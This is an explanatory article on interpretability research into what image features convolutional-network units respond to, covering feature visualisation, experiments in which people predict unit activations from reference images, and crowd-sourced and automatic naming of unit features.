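# How people infer what image features neural network units respond to

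## Units, example images and the guessing task

An image-recognition network is a program that takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label, such as "wasp" or "school bus". It calculates the label in many layers, each containing many units whose output is high for some pictures and low for others. The units take shape during training, as an algorithm adjusts millions of internal numbers until the labels come out right. Because nobody programs the units by hand, even the people who built the network usually cannot say what a given unit responds to. One way to find out is to look at pictures that make the unit respond strongly. Since about 2020, researchers have tested how well this works by showing people such pictures and asking them to predict the unit's response to new ones.

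### What a unit is

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks. A layer in such a network holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The program slides each filter across the picture or the previous layer's output, and at every position it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid that shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. This grid is one channel of the layer (some papers call it a feature map), and the experiments treat each channel as one unit.

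A grid is awkward to rank, so researchers average it over all positions. For unit $k$ and image $x$, with a grid $A_k(x)$ that has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the activation is

$$a_k(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}A_k(x)_{ij}$$

Suppose the grid has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, and the unit's value is 20 at the 49 positions where a wasp sits and 0 everywhere else. The activation is 49 × 20 / 196 = 5. A picture that gives a value of 5 at every position has the same activation, because averaging discards position. Averaging also tends to rank a picture with the pattern repeated all over it above a picture with one perfect instance.

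The features a unit can respond to depend a good deal on its depth in the network. A filter in the first layer covers only a few pixels, so it can respond to a colour or a short edge but not to a whole object such as a dog. Filters in the next layer work on the output of the first, so they can respond to arrangements of edges, such as corners or stripes, over a somewhat larger patch of the image. After many such layers, a unit draws on most of the image and combines many simpler patterns, so it can respond to an eye, a wheel or a whole animal.

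Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, checked this progression with pictures in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the regions where its response was unusually high and measured how much these overlapped with the regions marked for each concept. In AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more units for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. The shared area only had to exceed 4% of the combined area to count as a match, so a unit's label is the best fit but may be a loose one. Some units don't fit any single label. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows one that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

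### Two kinds of reference image

A unit's reference images are the pictures used to explain it. The simplest are natural references, which are ordinary photographs from a dataset. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) worked with InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through it and sorted them by how strongly they activated a unit. They took the strongly activating references from the top of the list and the minimally activating images, shown for contrast, from the bottom. The researchers divided each end of the list into ten groups and gave every participant one image from each group, nine as references and one as a test image, so different people saw different photographs of comparable strength.

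The main argument for making reference images from scratch is that a photograph always contains more than the feature in question. The method is called feature visualisation, or activation maximisation. It starts from an image of random noise. For every pixel, the program computes the rate at which the unit's activation would change as the pixel's value increases. Together, these rates form the gradient. The program then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process. The network's weights stay fixed.

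Climbing the gradient with no further constraint gives poor results. The image fills with fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the unit very strongly and look like nothing to a person. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the objective as

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\,\big[a_k(x)-R(x)\big]$$

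The first term rewards a strong response from the unit. The second, the regularisation penalty $R(x)$, grows as the image becomes less like a natural one. One common choice for $R$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is large for noise and small for smooth surfaces. Each step of the climb then reads

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon_1\frac{\partial a_k(x_t)}{\partial x_t}-\epsilon_2\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

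where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set how far the image moves towards activation and away from the penalty. The penalty has a cost, since sharp edges are also differences between neighbouring pixels and smoothing weakens them along with the noise. Another remedy, which Olah and colleagues use, is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns which survive small movements can build up.

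Different random starts often end in nearly the same picture, which is a problem for a unit that responds to several kinds of thing. When a study needs nine images, it adds a diversity term $D$ and optimises all of them together:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a_k(x_i)-R(x_i)\big]+\lambda\,D(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

In the version by Olah and colleagues, the program summarises the textures of each image by recording which channels of a layer respond together. It then compares the summaries for every pair of images, and $D$ is lower the more alike they are. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much activation can be lost to gain variety. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, searched for the largest $\lambda$ at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.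 If $\lambda$ is too large, the images can also contain details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

Feature visualisations depend heavily on human judgement, although they look like direct evidence of what a unit responds to. An essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers kept the changes to the method that made the pictures more intelligible to them. An intelligible picture is therefore weak evidence of an intelligible unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases of their own, and describes newer methods that search over prompts for a diffusion model (an image generator) instead of over pixels. Whether the synthetic pictures help people is a separate question that experiments can answer. In the first such test, by Borowski and colleagues, people did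 better with photographs (92% correct) than with feature visualisations (82%), and later work found that visualisations can mislead.

### One trial, step by step

The standard experiment is a two-choice task. The following trial is invented, and so are all its activation values.

A participant sees nine photographs of wasps, hornets and bees on the right of the screen. These are the strongly activating references for one unit, with activations between 7.8 and 9.5. Nine minimally activating images, including a snowfield, a grey sea and a white plate, are on the left, with activations between −6.3 and −5.0. (Activations can be negative when researchers record them before the network sets negative values to zero.) Two new photographs, the query images, are in the middle. One shows a hornet on a window frame (activation 8.4) and the other shows a foggy harbour (activation −5.6). The participant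 doesn't see the activations and has to pick the query image that activates the unit more.

Each query image has the numbers 1, 2 and 3 below it, for "not confident", "somewhat confident" and "very confident", so one click records both the choice and the confidence. Our participant clicks the 3 under the hornet, and a green frame appears around the image to show that the answer was right. Some studies give this feedback after every trial, others only during practice.

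All nine references are yellow, all are striped and all show an insect, so the unit could be responding to any of these three features. Each hypothesis would also lead the participant to choose the hornet over the harbour. A researcher who sees the right answer therefore cannot tell which hypothesis the participant had in mind, or whether there was any beyond "it looks like the ones on the right". The green frame doesn't help the participant decide between them either, since it would have appeared under all three.

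Other query images would do better:

| Query images | Choice if the feature is "yellow" | Choice if it is "striped" | Choice if it is "insect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornet or foggy harbour | Hornet | Hornet | Hornet |
| Lemon or zebra | Lemon | Zebra | No preference |
| Black beetle or zebra | No preference | Zebra | Beetle |
| Lemon or black beetle | Lemon | No preference | Beetle |

If the zebra has an activation of 7.1, the lemon 0.9 and the beetle 0.3, then feedback on the lemon and the zebra counts against "yellow", and feedback on the beetle and the zebra counts against "insect". A pair of query images can separate two hypotheses only if the hypotheses predict different choices. This is cleanest when each image contains one of the candidate features and lacks the other. Even then, the unit may respond to a combination of features. If it responds most to yellow and black stripes, the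 zebra will still activate it more than the lemon, and only a pair such as a zebra and a strip of yellow-and-black barrier tape would reveal the difference. Minimally activating images can also help, but only if they happen to be near misses. A lemon among them on the left of the screen would have counted against "yellow" from the start, whereas a snowfield does not.

Real photographs raise the same difficulty, because things that occur together in the world occur together in datasets. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most strongly would probably show birds, along with beaks, claws and blue sky. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch is responding to the bird or to the branch. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) note in *How Well do Feature Visualizations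 Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that dog eyes almost always appear with dog faces, which makes it hard to separate their effects on a unit using photographs alone.

A feature visualisation by Olah and colleagues showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they added the diversity term, some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. One of the photographs that activated the unit happened to show a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. Since a spoon has no head, the photograph is evidence against the dog-head guess, as the zebra is in the invented example.

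Experimenters can also build such cases on purpose. In a test with 50 units of InceptionV1, *Feature Accentuation* (2024) used pairs of query images that a numerical measure rated about equally similar to a target image, although only one of the two activated the unit. Participants therefore gain little by picking the image that looks more like the target overall. Most early experiments instead took query images from the two extremes of the ranking, to find out how well people can do under the best conditions.

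### Chance, practice and attention

Someone who clicks at random gets half the trials right on average, so the baseline is 50%. Luck matters in a short session, since over 40 trials about one random clicker in 25 would get 26 or more right. If a person knows the answer on a share $s$ of the trials and guesses on the rest, the expected accuracy is $s+(1-s)/2$, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to knowing the answer on 60% of the trials. "Knowing the answer" here means having some reliable ground for the choice, whatever that ground is.

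Participants do practice trials first to learn the task. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used at least five hand-picked practice trials, followed by 40 real trials. In the 2021 experiment, participants had to repeat blocks of four practice trials until they got a whole block right. Borowski and colleagues used different units for the practice and main trials so that participants could not carry over what they had learned about a particular unit.

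Researchers mix catch trials, which have an obvious answer, in with the real trials. In the laboratory version, one query image is an exact copy of a reference image. Participants who miss several catch trials are probably tired, distracted or clicking at random. In their 2023 online experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues discarded data from participants who got fewer than four out of five right. Passing shows only that participants paid attention and understood the instructions, because they can match two identical images without any idea of the feature.

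The instructions contain very little guidance on how to choose. Lay participants in the laboratory heard about a computer program's "favorite images". Zimmermann and colleagues avoided telling people to attend to colours or shapes, because such a hint would have biased the results. Participants have to find their own strategy, and researchers cannot tell from a click which one they found.

People can choose correctly in the guessing task without knowing what feature the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a real trial in which sorting the pictures by subject is enough to get the answer. The minimally activating images make it clear that the unit is not a corn detector, but it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common. The paper also describes a control that replaces the strongly activating references with images that carry almost no information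 about the feature and leaves the rest of the trial unchanged. If the task measured only how well people understand the feature, their accuracy should fall to 50%. Any accuracy reliably above that would have to come from something other than understanding the feature.

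## What people write when asked to name a unit's feature

A click in the two-choice task doesn't show what feature the participant had in mind. One solution is to have people write the feature down, which researchers tried several years before the two-choice experiments. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) collected names for units' features from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on 1,000 object categories from ImageNet and the other on 205 scene categories, such as bedrooms and bookstores, from a collection called Places. They wanted to know whether the scene network had developed units that respond to objects, even though its training data didn't label the objects in each picture.

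### The naming task

The workers saw each of a unit's top images cut down to the region that drove the unit's response. To find that region, the researchers covered one small square of the image at a time, at about 5,000 positions, and mapped how much the response changed. Combining the maps from a unit's top images showed how large an area the unit depends on. In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, this area averaged about 72 pixels across, although the architecture allows for 195.

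A worker saw the 60 segmented images that activated one unit most strongly, and did three things:

1. Type a name for what the images have in common, in any words.
2. Mark the images that do not fit the name.
3. Assign the name to one of six types of feature.

The types, from low-level to high-level, are simple elements and colours (horizontal lines, blue), materials and textures (wood, a square grid), regions and surfaces (road, grass), object parts (head, leg), objects (car, person) and scenes (kitchen, corridor). To check workers' attention, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative activations. Workers could submit the task only after marking all three as not fitting.

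Zhou and colleagues measure agreement by precision, the percentage of a unit's top-ranked images that the worker accepted as fitting the name. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, meaning that the name fit more than 45 of the 60 images. Precision doesn't measure whether a second worker would choose the same name, and a different name might fit the images equally well.

Among the units that passed, simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. The object network had more units for simple elements and object parts, with parts most common around the fourth convolutional layer. The scene network had more units for objects and scenes. In its last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units (55%) detected objects, including 15 for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. The object network had 15 units for dogs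 at the same stage, which is less surprising because ImageNet has many animal categories.

The names seem to reflect something in the network. Zhou and colleagues matched them by hand to the labels in SUN, a database of scene photographs with every object marked, and worked out which objects best distinguish one kind of scene from another. The number of units named after an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the most informative, but only at 0.54 with how often the object appears in the database. If workers had simply been typing the names of common things, the second correlation would probably be the higher one.

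### Why the familiar word wins

That result supports the object names as a group, but any single name can still be wrong. For example, the top images for the invented unit in the previous section all show yellow, striped insects. A worker could type "wasp", "insect", "yellow" or "stripes", and each name would score a precision of 100%. Workers have no incentive to look for a second name once the first one fits. "Wasp" is also the easiest choice, because this one familiar word covers everything the images share, including the colour and the stripes. Cutting the images down to the active region removes much of the background, so the worker is less likely to type "garden", but the wasp and its stripes still appear together, so the worker can't tell which of them the unit responds to.

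A familiar word can also be too broad. The six lamp units in the scene network each responded to a particular type of lamp, and the nine units for people differed in the size of the figures or in what the people were doing. "Lamp" is a correct name for all six lamp units, but it would be little help in predicting which of two lamps activates a given unit more strongly.

This probably inflates the share of units with object names. It is less of a problem for the comparison between the two networks, because the workers named both sets of units in the same way, so a general habit of writing object names would have raised the count for both.

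### A fixed list instead of free words

Three years later, in Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues assigned labels automatically instead of asking people to name each unit's feature. Their dataset, Broden, has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. A unit's label is the concept whose marked regions best overlap the unit's strongest responses (the top 0.5% across all positions in all images).

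Bau and colleagues compared Network Dissection's labels with names that people had written for the same units in an earlier study. They showed raters 15 images for each unit of a scene-trained AlexNet, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked them, yes or no, whether a phrase described most of the patches. They kept the units for which raters accepted the human-written name. A second group of raters then judged the same names, which gives a baseline for the Network Dissection labels.

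| Convolutional layer | Units with an accepted human name | Human names accepted by the second group | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The human names did better in every layer, though the comparison favours them because it leaves out units that people misnamed, even if Network Dissection labelled them correctly. The gap is largest in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures matched good descriptions for only a minority of units. People can type any phrase, but Network Dissection can only use concepts on its list. The table also shows that yes-or-no ratings are inconsistent, since the second group of raters rejected about a quarter of the second-layer names that the first group had accepted.

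When the human name for a unit differs from its label, the human name is sometimes an object and sometimes a pattern. For one unit in the fourth layer, the human name was "windows" and the label was "chequered", which fits the idea that people tend to name objects. But for another unit in that layer, the human name was "horizontal lines" and the label was "crosswalk". A façade of windows resembles a chequerboard and a crosswalk consists of parallel stripes, so in both cases the highlighted patches fit either answer, and raters who see only those patches cannot tell which is correct.

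A large advantage of the fixed list is that a program can apply it thousands of times. Bau and colleagues used this to test whether random mixtures of units would look as meaningful as single units. They rotated the 256 units of the fifth layer, so that each new "unit" was a weighted mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carries exactly the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. They also found almost no colour units in a network that had learned to add colour to black-and-white pictures. Both results suggest that the labels depend on what the network learned, and would not fit just any set of pictures.

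### Testing a name beyond the top images

Raters who see only a unit's top images can judge whether a name fits those images, but not whether it also fits many images that do not activate the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a unit that responds to pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They score each candidate name on recall, precision and intersection over union. Recall is the share of strongly activating images that fit the name. Precision is the share of images fitting the name that activate the unit strongly. Intersection over union is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the unit strongly, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

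| Name | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall doesn't penalize names that are too broad, so "animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet". "Dog" has perfect precision even though it is too narrow. The measure Zhou and colleagues called precision is recall in this vocabulary, because it considers only the strongly activating images.

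The paper turns the example into two tests for any scoring method. One removes half of the correct name's labels at random, which makes the name too narrow, and the other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Of 18 measures, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed, as did AUC, a measure of how reliably one group of images ranks above another. The paper considers the two-choice task of Zimmermann and colleagues similar to AUC.

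Correlation is a natural choice for a rating study. Let $a_i$ be the unit's activation for image $i$, and let $c_i$ say whether the image fits the description. With means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ over all $N$ images,

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

But every image now needs a human rating. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that evaluating one description of one unit costs about $600 with three raters per image.

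Raters also make mistakes, and when a feature is rare, they wrongly accept far more images than they correctly accept. On five units with clear features such as "lizard", the 2025 study found that raters disagreed with the dataset's own labels 13% of the time. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, used ten units and put the error rate at about 23%. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show a lizard. At an error rate of 23%, a rater who went through them all would correctly accept about 38 lizards and wrongly accept almost 11,500 other images. Some of the measured error may come from the dataset's labels rather than the raters. The working conditions probably contributed too, since a task with 15 images took about 15 seconds and paid five cents, according to the paper's supplement.

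The 2026 study uses two techniques to make such ratings usable. The researchers mostly show raters images for which the product inside the sum above is probably large, because these affect the correlation most. They find these images by estimating $c_i$ with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They then reweight the ratings so that this selection does not bias the result.

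The other technique replaces majority voting with Bayes' rule. If $m$ raters judge an image and $r$ of them say that it fits, with error rate $\eta$ and prior probability $\beta$, the probability that it really fits is

$$P(\text{fits}\mid r)=\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^r\eta^{m-r}}{\beta(1-\eta)^r\eta^{m-r}+(1-\beta)\eta^r(1-\eta)^{m-r}}$$

With the study's error rate $\eta$ of 23% and prior $\beta$ of 5%, an image that gets two "yes" answers out of three has only a 15% probability of fitting, although a majority vote would count it as fitting. Three "yes" answers raise the probability to only 66%. The researchers also ran a version in which SigLIP supplies a separate prior for each image, so the final score combines human and machine judgement.

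With these savings, the researchers tested 1,000 descriptions for $2,160, using 180 images per description and three raters per image. Crowd ratings can therefore be reliable when combined in a carefully weighted average, but a handful of raw ratings for a rare feature is of little use. On a small budget, it may not be worth hiring people, because in the validation test SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description. Human ratings alone were more accurate only above about 1,000 per description.

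### Descriptions written by machines

Five automatic methods produced all the descriptions in the 2026 study. They described 100 units in each of two networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Two of the methods, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, use large language models to write free-form descriptions. MAIA can also generate or edit images to test a guess. The other three methods choose from a set of existing concepts. The table gives the average correlation between description and activation, once with SigLIP's prior and once with the same prior for every image.

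| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, same prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, same prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Even the best of these correlations, 0.245, means that the description accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the unit's activation. Part of the reason is that each description is limited to a single concept, as it also is when a person is asked for one name per unit. When Linear Explanations could combine weighted concepts, using an average of 4.7 per unit, its score on ResNet-50 in a purely automatic evaluation rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

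The lead of Linear Explanations should be treated with some caution, because the method learned its descriptions from SigLIP's outputs and SigLIP also supplied the prior in two of the columns. With the same prior for every image, its advantage over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant on either network. The language models' poor results are harder to discount. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes them to uneven quality and to these methods' reliance on top images, which makes the descriptions too specific to cover the unit's weaker responses. The 2025 version ran these methods with GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.1 model, both from 2024, so newer models may well write better descriptions. Raters without specialist knowledge may also favour simple descriptions over more exact ones.

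The instructions may encourage this over-specificity, which is the opposite of the "lamp" problem. Under the prompt in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model receives at most five top examples and must write one short, specific sentence without hedging. In early results, adding heatmaps of the relevant regions typically raised the F1 score on new examples by about 0.2. Zhou and colleagues had cut their images down to the active region for much the same purpose.

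*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) used language models both to name the features of learned directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units, and to test those names. One language model receives written captions for the patches of five top images, along with each patch's activation, and names the feature. A model then uses that name to predict activations for five other top images and five random ones, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The researchers validated this score in a user study, but mixing top and random images is one of the evaluation methods that failed the tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. With so few random images, the test will rarely include one that fits an overly broad name but produces little activation.

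Models can also label pictures in place of human raters. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, a vision-language model labelled pictures under the same instructions as human annotators. In four of the five experiments with three annotators, the model agreed with a given annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. In the fifth, the annotators judged 114 objects to be stick-like but no longer recognisable as a baseball bat, and the model labelled 53 of these as a clear bat. The object had kept its shape but lost its identity in 87.5% of the pictures according to the annotators, and in 37.5% according to the model.

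## The first laboratory test of guessing a unit's preferred image

By 2020, many researchers were using feature visualisations to study image networks, but nobody had tested whether the pictures help people predict how a unit inside a network responds. Experiments on other explanation methods had asked people about a network's final decision, such as the label it gives a photograph. In the survey by Borowski and colleagues, studies in which explanations helped were only slightly more common than those in which they made no clear difference or did harm. Their Experiment I applied the two-choice task to units in the intermediate layers of InceptionV1. They included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised to find that these helped people more than the synthetic images did.

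### Ten people, 45 units and three conditions

InceptionV1 contains nine blocks called Inception modules, numbered from 3a near the input to 5b near the output. Each module processes its input in four parallel branches. Three use different filter sizes (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5), and the fourth pools neighbouring values before filtering them. The researchers drew one unit at random from every branch of every module, 36 in all. They added nine units, one per module, whose feature visualisations looked easy to interpret. Seven came from the overview published with *Feature Visualization*, and the researchers picked the other two, in modules 5a and 5b, themselves.

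All ten participants were familiar with convolutional networks, and most were also familiar with feature visualisation, but none knew the experiment's purpose. They sat in a darkened chamber with their chins on a rest, 60 cm from the screen. They had unlimited time for each trial and got feedback after it.

Each participant judged every unit under three conditions. In the natural condition, the references were nine strongly activating and nine minimally activating photographs. In the synthetic condition, they were nine images computed to raise the unit's activation as far as possible and nine computed to lower it. In the third condition, participants saw only the two query images. The query images were always photographs, and they differed between conditions, so participants could not reuse an answer.

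The condition without references tests whether people can do well without knowing anything about the unit. If they could do so by always choosing the photograph with the clearer object, or the more colourful one, they would score well above 50% in this condition. They scored close to chance, so the higher scores in the other two conditions must come from the reference images, though we can't tell from this result what people learned from them.

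### More accurate, more confident and faster

Participants chose correctly on 92 ± 2% of trials with photographs and 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic images (± two standard errors), so they made more than twice as many mistakes with the synthetic images. The gap can't be due to a stronger group in one condition, because every participant did both. Lapses of attention don't explain it either, since participants missed only two of 180 catch trials.

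On the trials they got right, participants were very confident much more often with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average. They were both faster and more accurate with photographs, although people often have to slow down to be more accurate. A quick, confident answer may mean that the feature was clear, or just that one query image looked a lot like the references at first glance.

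Before the main trials, participants also used a slider to rate how intuitive a set of synthetic images was as an explanation of photographs that activate the same unit. They rated three units, all from the hand-picked overview. The ratings varied widely between participants and were about neutral on average. So people can make good use of synthetic images that they don't find particularly intuitive.

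Photographs helped more than synthetic images in most layers and branches. Accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with depth, although units in the first and last modules seemed slightly harder with both kinds of image. Borowski and colleagues had expected the early layers to be easier with synthetic images, presumably because units there respond to simple patterns such as stripes and colours. They suspect the diversity term, and settings they had not tuned to each layer, made the synthetic images for these units worse.

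The nine hand-picked units test the common worry that publications on feature visualisation show only the best-looking examples. Accuracy was slightly higher for these units than for random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant with photographs (p = 0.59) or with synthetic images (p = 0.18). It was significant when the researchers analysed both conditions together (p = 0.035). With only ten participants, a small effect is easy to miss, so hand-picking may well help a little. Even for units chosen because their synthetic images look clear, people still did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

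### Why 92% is an upper bound

To see how well people can do at best, Borowski and colleagues planned to take 200 photographs from each end of the ranking of 50,000 and to draw the query images from the 20 most extreme at each end. After the experiments, they found that a small error in their code had drawn the strongly activating query images from ranks 91 to 110 instead. The minimally activating ones came from the bottom 20 as planned. The error hardly matters, since rank 110 is still in the top quarter of one per cent. If anything, it made the task slightly harder, because the right answer usually activated the unit a little less than the references did.

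The query images for each unit came from a pool of 40 photographs, or 0.08% of the dataset. Photographs from the middle of the ranking may contain a faint or partial version of the feature, or something that resembles it. A person needs a much more exact idea of the feature to tell two of those apart than to tell a hornet from a foggy harbour, and the experiment doesn't measure whether people have such an idea.

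Several other choices also raised accuracy, including the nine references on each side, the feedback and the unlimited time. The researchers therefore treat their accuracies as an approximate upper bound on how much the images help, though they think participants might do even better if they knew, for example, a unit's location in the network. The bound doesn't apply to the gap between the accuracies. An accuracy of 92% leaves little room for improvement, so easy queries may hide part of the photographs' advantage. Harder queries, which a later study used, could widen or narrow the gap.

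*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) uses experiments on networks and mathematical proofs to question the reliability of feature visualisations. It also points out that the query images were chosen from the extremes. It argues that no visualisation method can guarantee correct predictions in general. For every function that an observer predicts correctly from its visualisation, there is another function of the same family that the observer would get wrong. An accuracy of 82% doesn't contradict this, because particular people may happen to predict particular units correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues explain the problem more intuitively by noting that a feature visualisation shows where a unit's response peaks, which is usually not enough to reconstruct the rest of the function.

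### Easy units and hard units

The averages don't show the large differences between units, so Borowski and colleagues compared the images and scores unit by unit. Each unit had only ten answers per condition, one from each participant, so its scores are noisy. If all ten people guess at random, there is about a 38% chance that four or fewer are right. If each has an 80% chance of being right, there is about an 11% chance that all ten are right.

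For the easiest units, all ten participants chose correctly under both conditions. The images for these units tend to show clear object parts, such as dogs versus humans or food versus cats, or clear shapes, such as round versus angular ones. One of these units, hand-picked from module 5a, has synthetic images that show bird-like structures. Zimmermann and colleagues later used it to explain their own task to new participants. For other units that at least eight participants got right under both conditions, colour or texture was also a cue.

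These units are easy partly because the two sets of references differ so much. If one side of the screen shows dogs and the other shows humans, the participant only has to decide which side a query image belongs to, and doesn't need to know whether the unit responds to snouts, fur or floppy ears. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* objects to this sorting by subject. A participant who did it could still score ten out of ten.

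Difficulty turned out to depend on the images as much as on the unit. The two lowest scores were both four out of ten:

| Unit | Right with photographs | Right with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Module 4d, 5 × 5 branch | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Module 5b, 5 × 5 branch | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In both cases, the same people did well when given references of the other type. Borowski and colleagues attributed the low scores to the diversity of the reference images. When nine images have little in common, a participant can think of many possible features and has no good reason to prefer one. The researchers also found it hard to identify any concept in the synthetic images for the 4d unit, so they were unsure what to compare.

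But that can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also say that the common feature in the 5b unit's synthetic images matches no familiar human concept, yet nine out of ten participants chose correctly with them. People can evidently match a pattern that they would struggle to name, an ability the naming tasks in the previous section could not detect.

Units were also hard to judge when the decisive feature was very small, or when a query image shared something with both sets of references. A unit in the pooling branch of module 4a had both problems. Its feature seems to be eyes, or perhaps small, round, earth-coloured shapes. For one participant, the right answer was a photograph of a frog. The strongly activating synthetic references contained eyes and earthy colours, but the minimally activating ones also contained eyes, along with structures that looked like limbs, so the eyes gave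 no basis for choosing between the query images. The frog's colours matched the strongly activating references, but its legs matched the minimally activating ones.

The eyes on the wrong side may have been a stray detail produced by the diversity term, which participants cannot tell from a real clue. Eight of ten people were still right about this unit with synthetic images, and nine with photographs. The query photographs differed between participants, so not everyone saw the frog, and some may have had an easier pair.

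The other example is a unit in the 3 × 3 branch of module 3a, near the input, which seems to respond to the direction of stripes. Both sets of photographs show stripes, but they are horizontal in one set and vertical in the other, so the feature must be their direction rather than stripes in general. Because the minimally activating photographs are so similar to the maximally activating ones, a participant can learn far more from them than from a snowfield or a white plate.

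In the synthetic images for the same unit, the lines seem to run in random directions. This is surprising because an image computed to activate the unit should show its preferred direction more purely than any photograph. The diversity term may be the cause here too. Nine pictures of the same stripes would be nearly identical, so the program may have added other lines to make them differ. Yet almost as many people were right with the unclear synthetic images (seven) as with the clear photographs (eight).

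Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants chose the right image, and that they don't know how the participants did it. Luck explains some of these answers but not many of the high scores, since if ten people guess, nine or more of them will be right only about 1% of the time. Participants probably used similarities that the researchers had overlooked or had not considered part of the feature.

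### Whether photographs have an unfair advantage

Borowski and colleagues consider the objection that photographs were bound to be the better references because the query images were also photographs. They reply that people mainly want explanations to understand how a network behaves on natural images, so a test should use natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualisation usually count its freedom from real photographs as a strength. According to *Feature Visualization*, optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. If so, a person who has seen the cause in isolation should recognise it in a photograph at least as well as someone who has seen only photographs.

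This is a good defence of the test, but it doesn't show that people learn more about the unit from photographs. For example, the top photographs for the feather unit from the first section would mostly show birds, with beaks and blue sky. The strongly activating query image comes from the same end of the ranking, so it probably shows a bird too. Someone with photographs as references can find it by matching the birds, the beaks or the sky. A synthetic image of nothing but feathers leaves these out, which is supposed to be its advantage, but in this test that gives people fewer ways to find the right answer.

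Borowski and colleagues say on their project page that participants are essentially judging which query image is more similar to the strongly activating references. Two photographs can be similar in many ways that don't affect the unit. Testing whether people have identified the feature that activates the unit requires query images that show the feature without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings without the feature. The group's next experiment tried to create such images by covering part of a photograph.

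The synthetic reference images also almost always produced activations about ten times as large as those of the reference photographs. Borowski and colleagues tried to match the activations by stopping the optimisation as soon as an image activated the unit as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had much weaker colour contrast and hardly showed anything recognisable, so they would not have made a fairer comparison.

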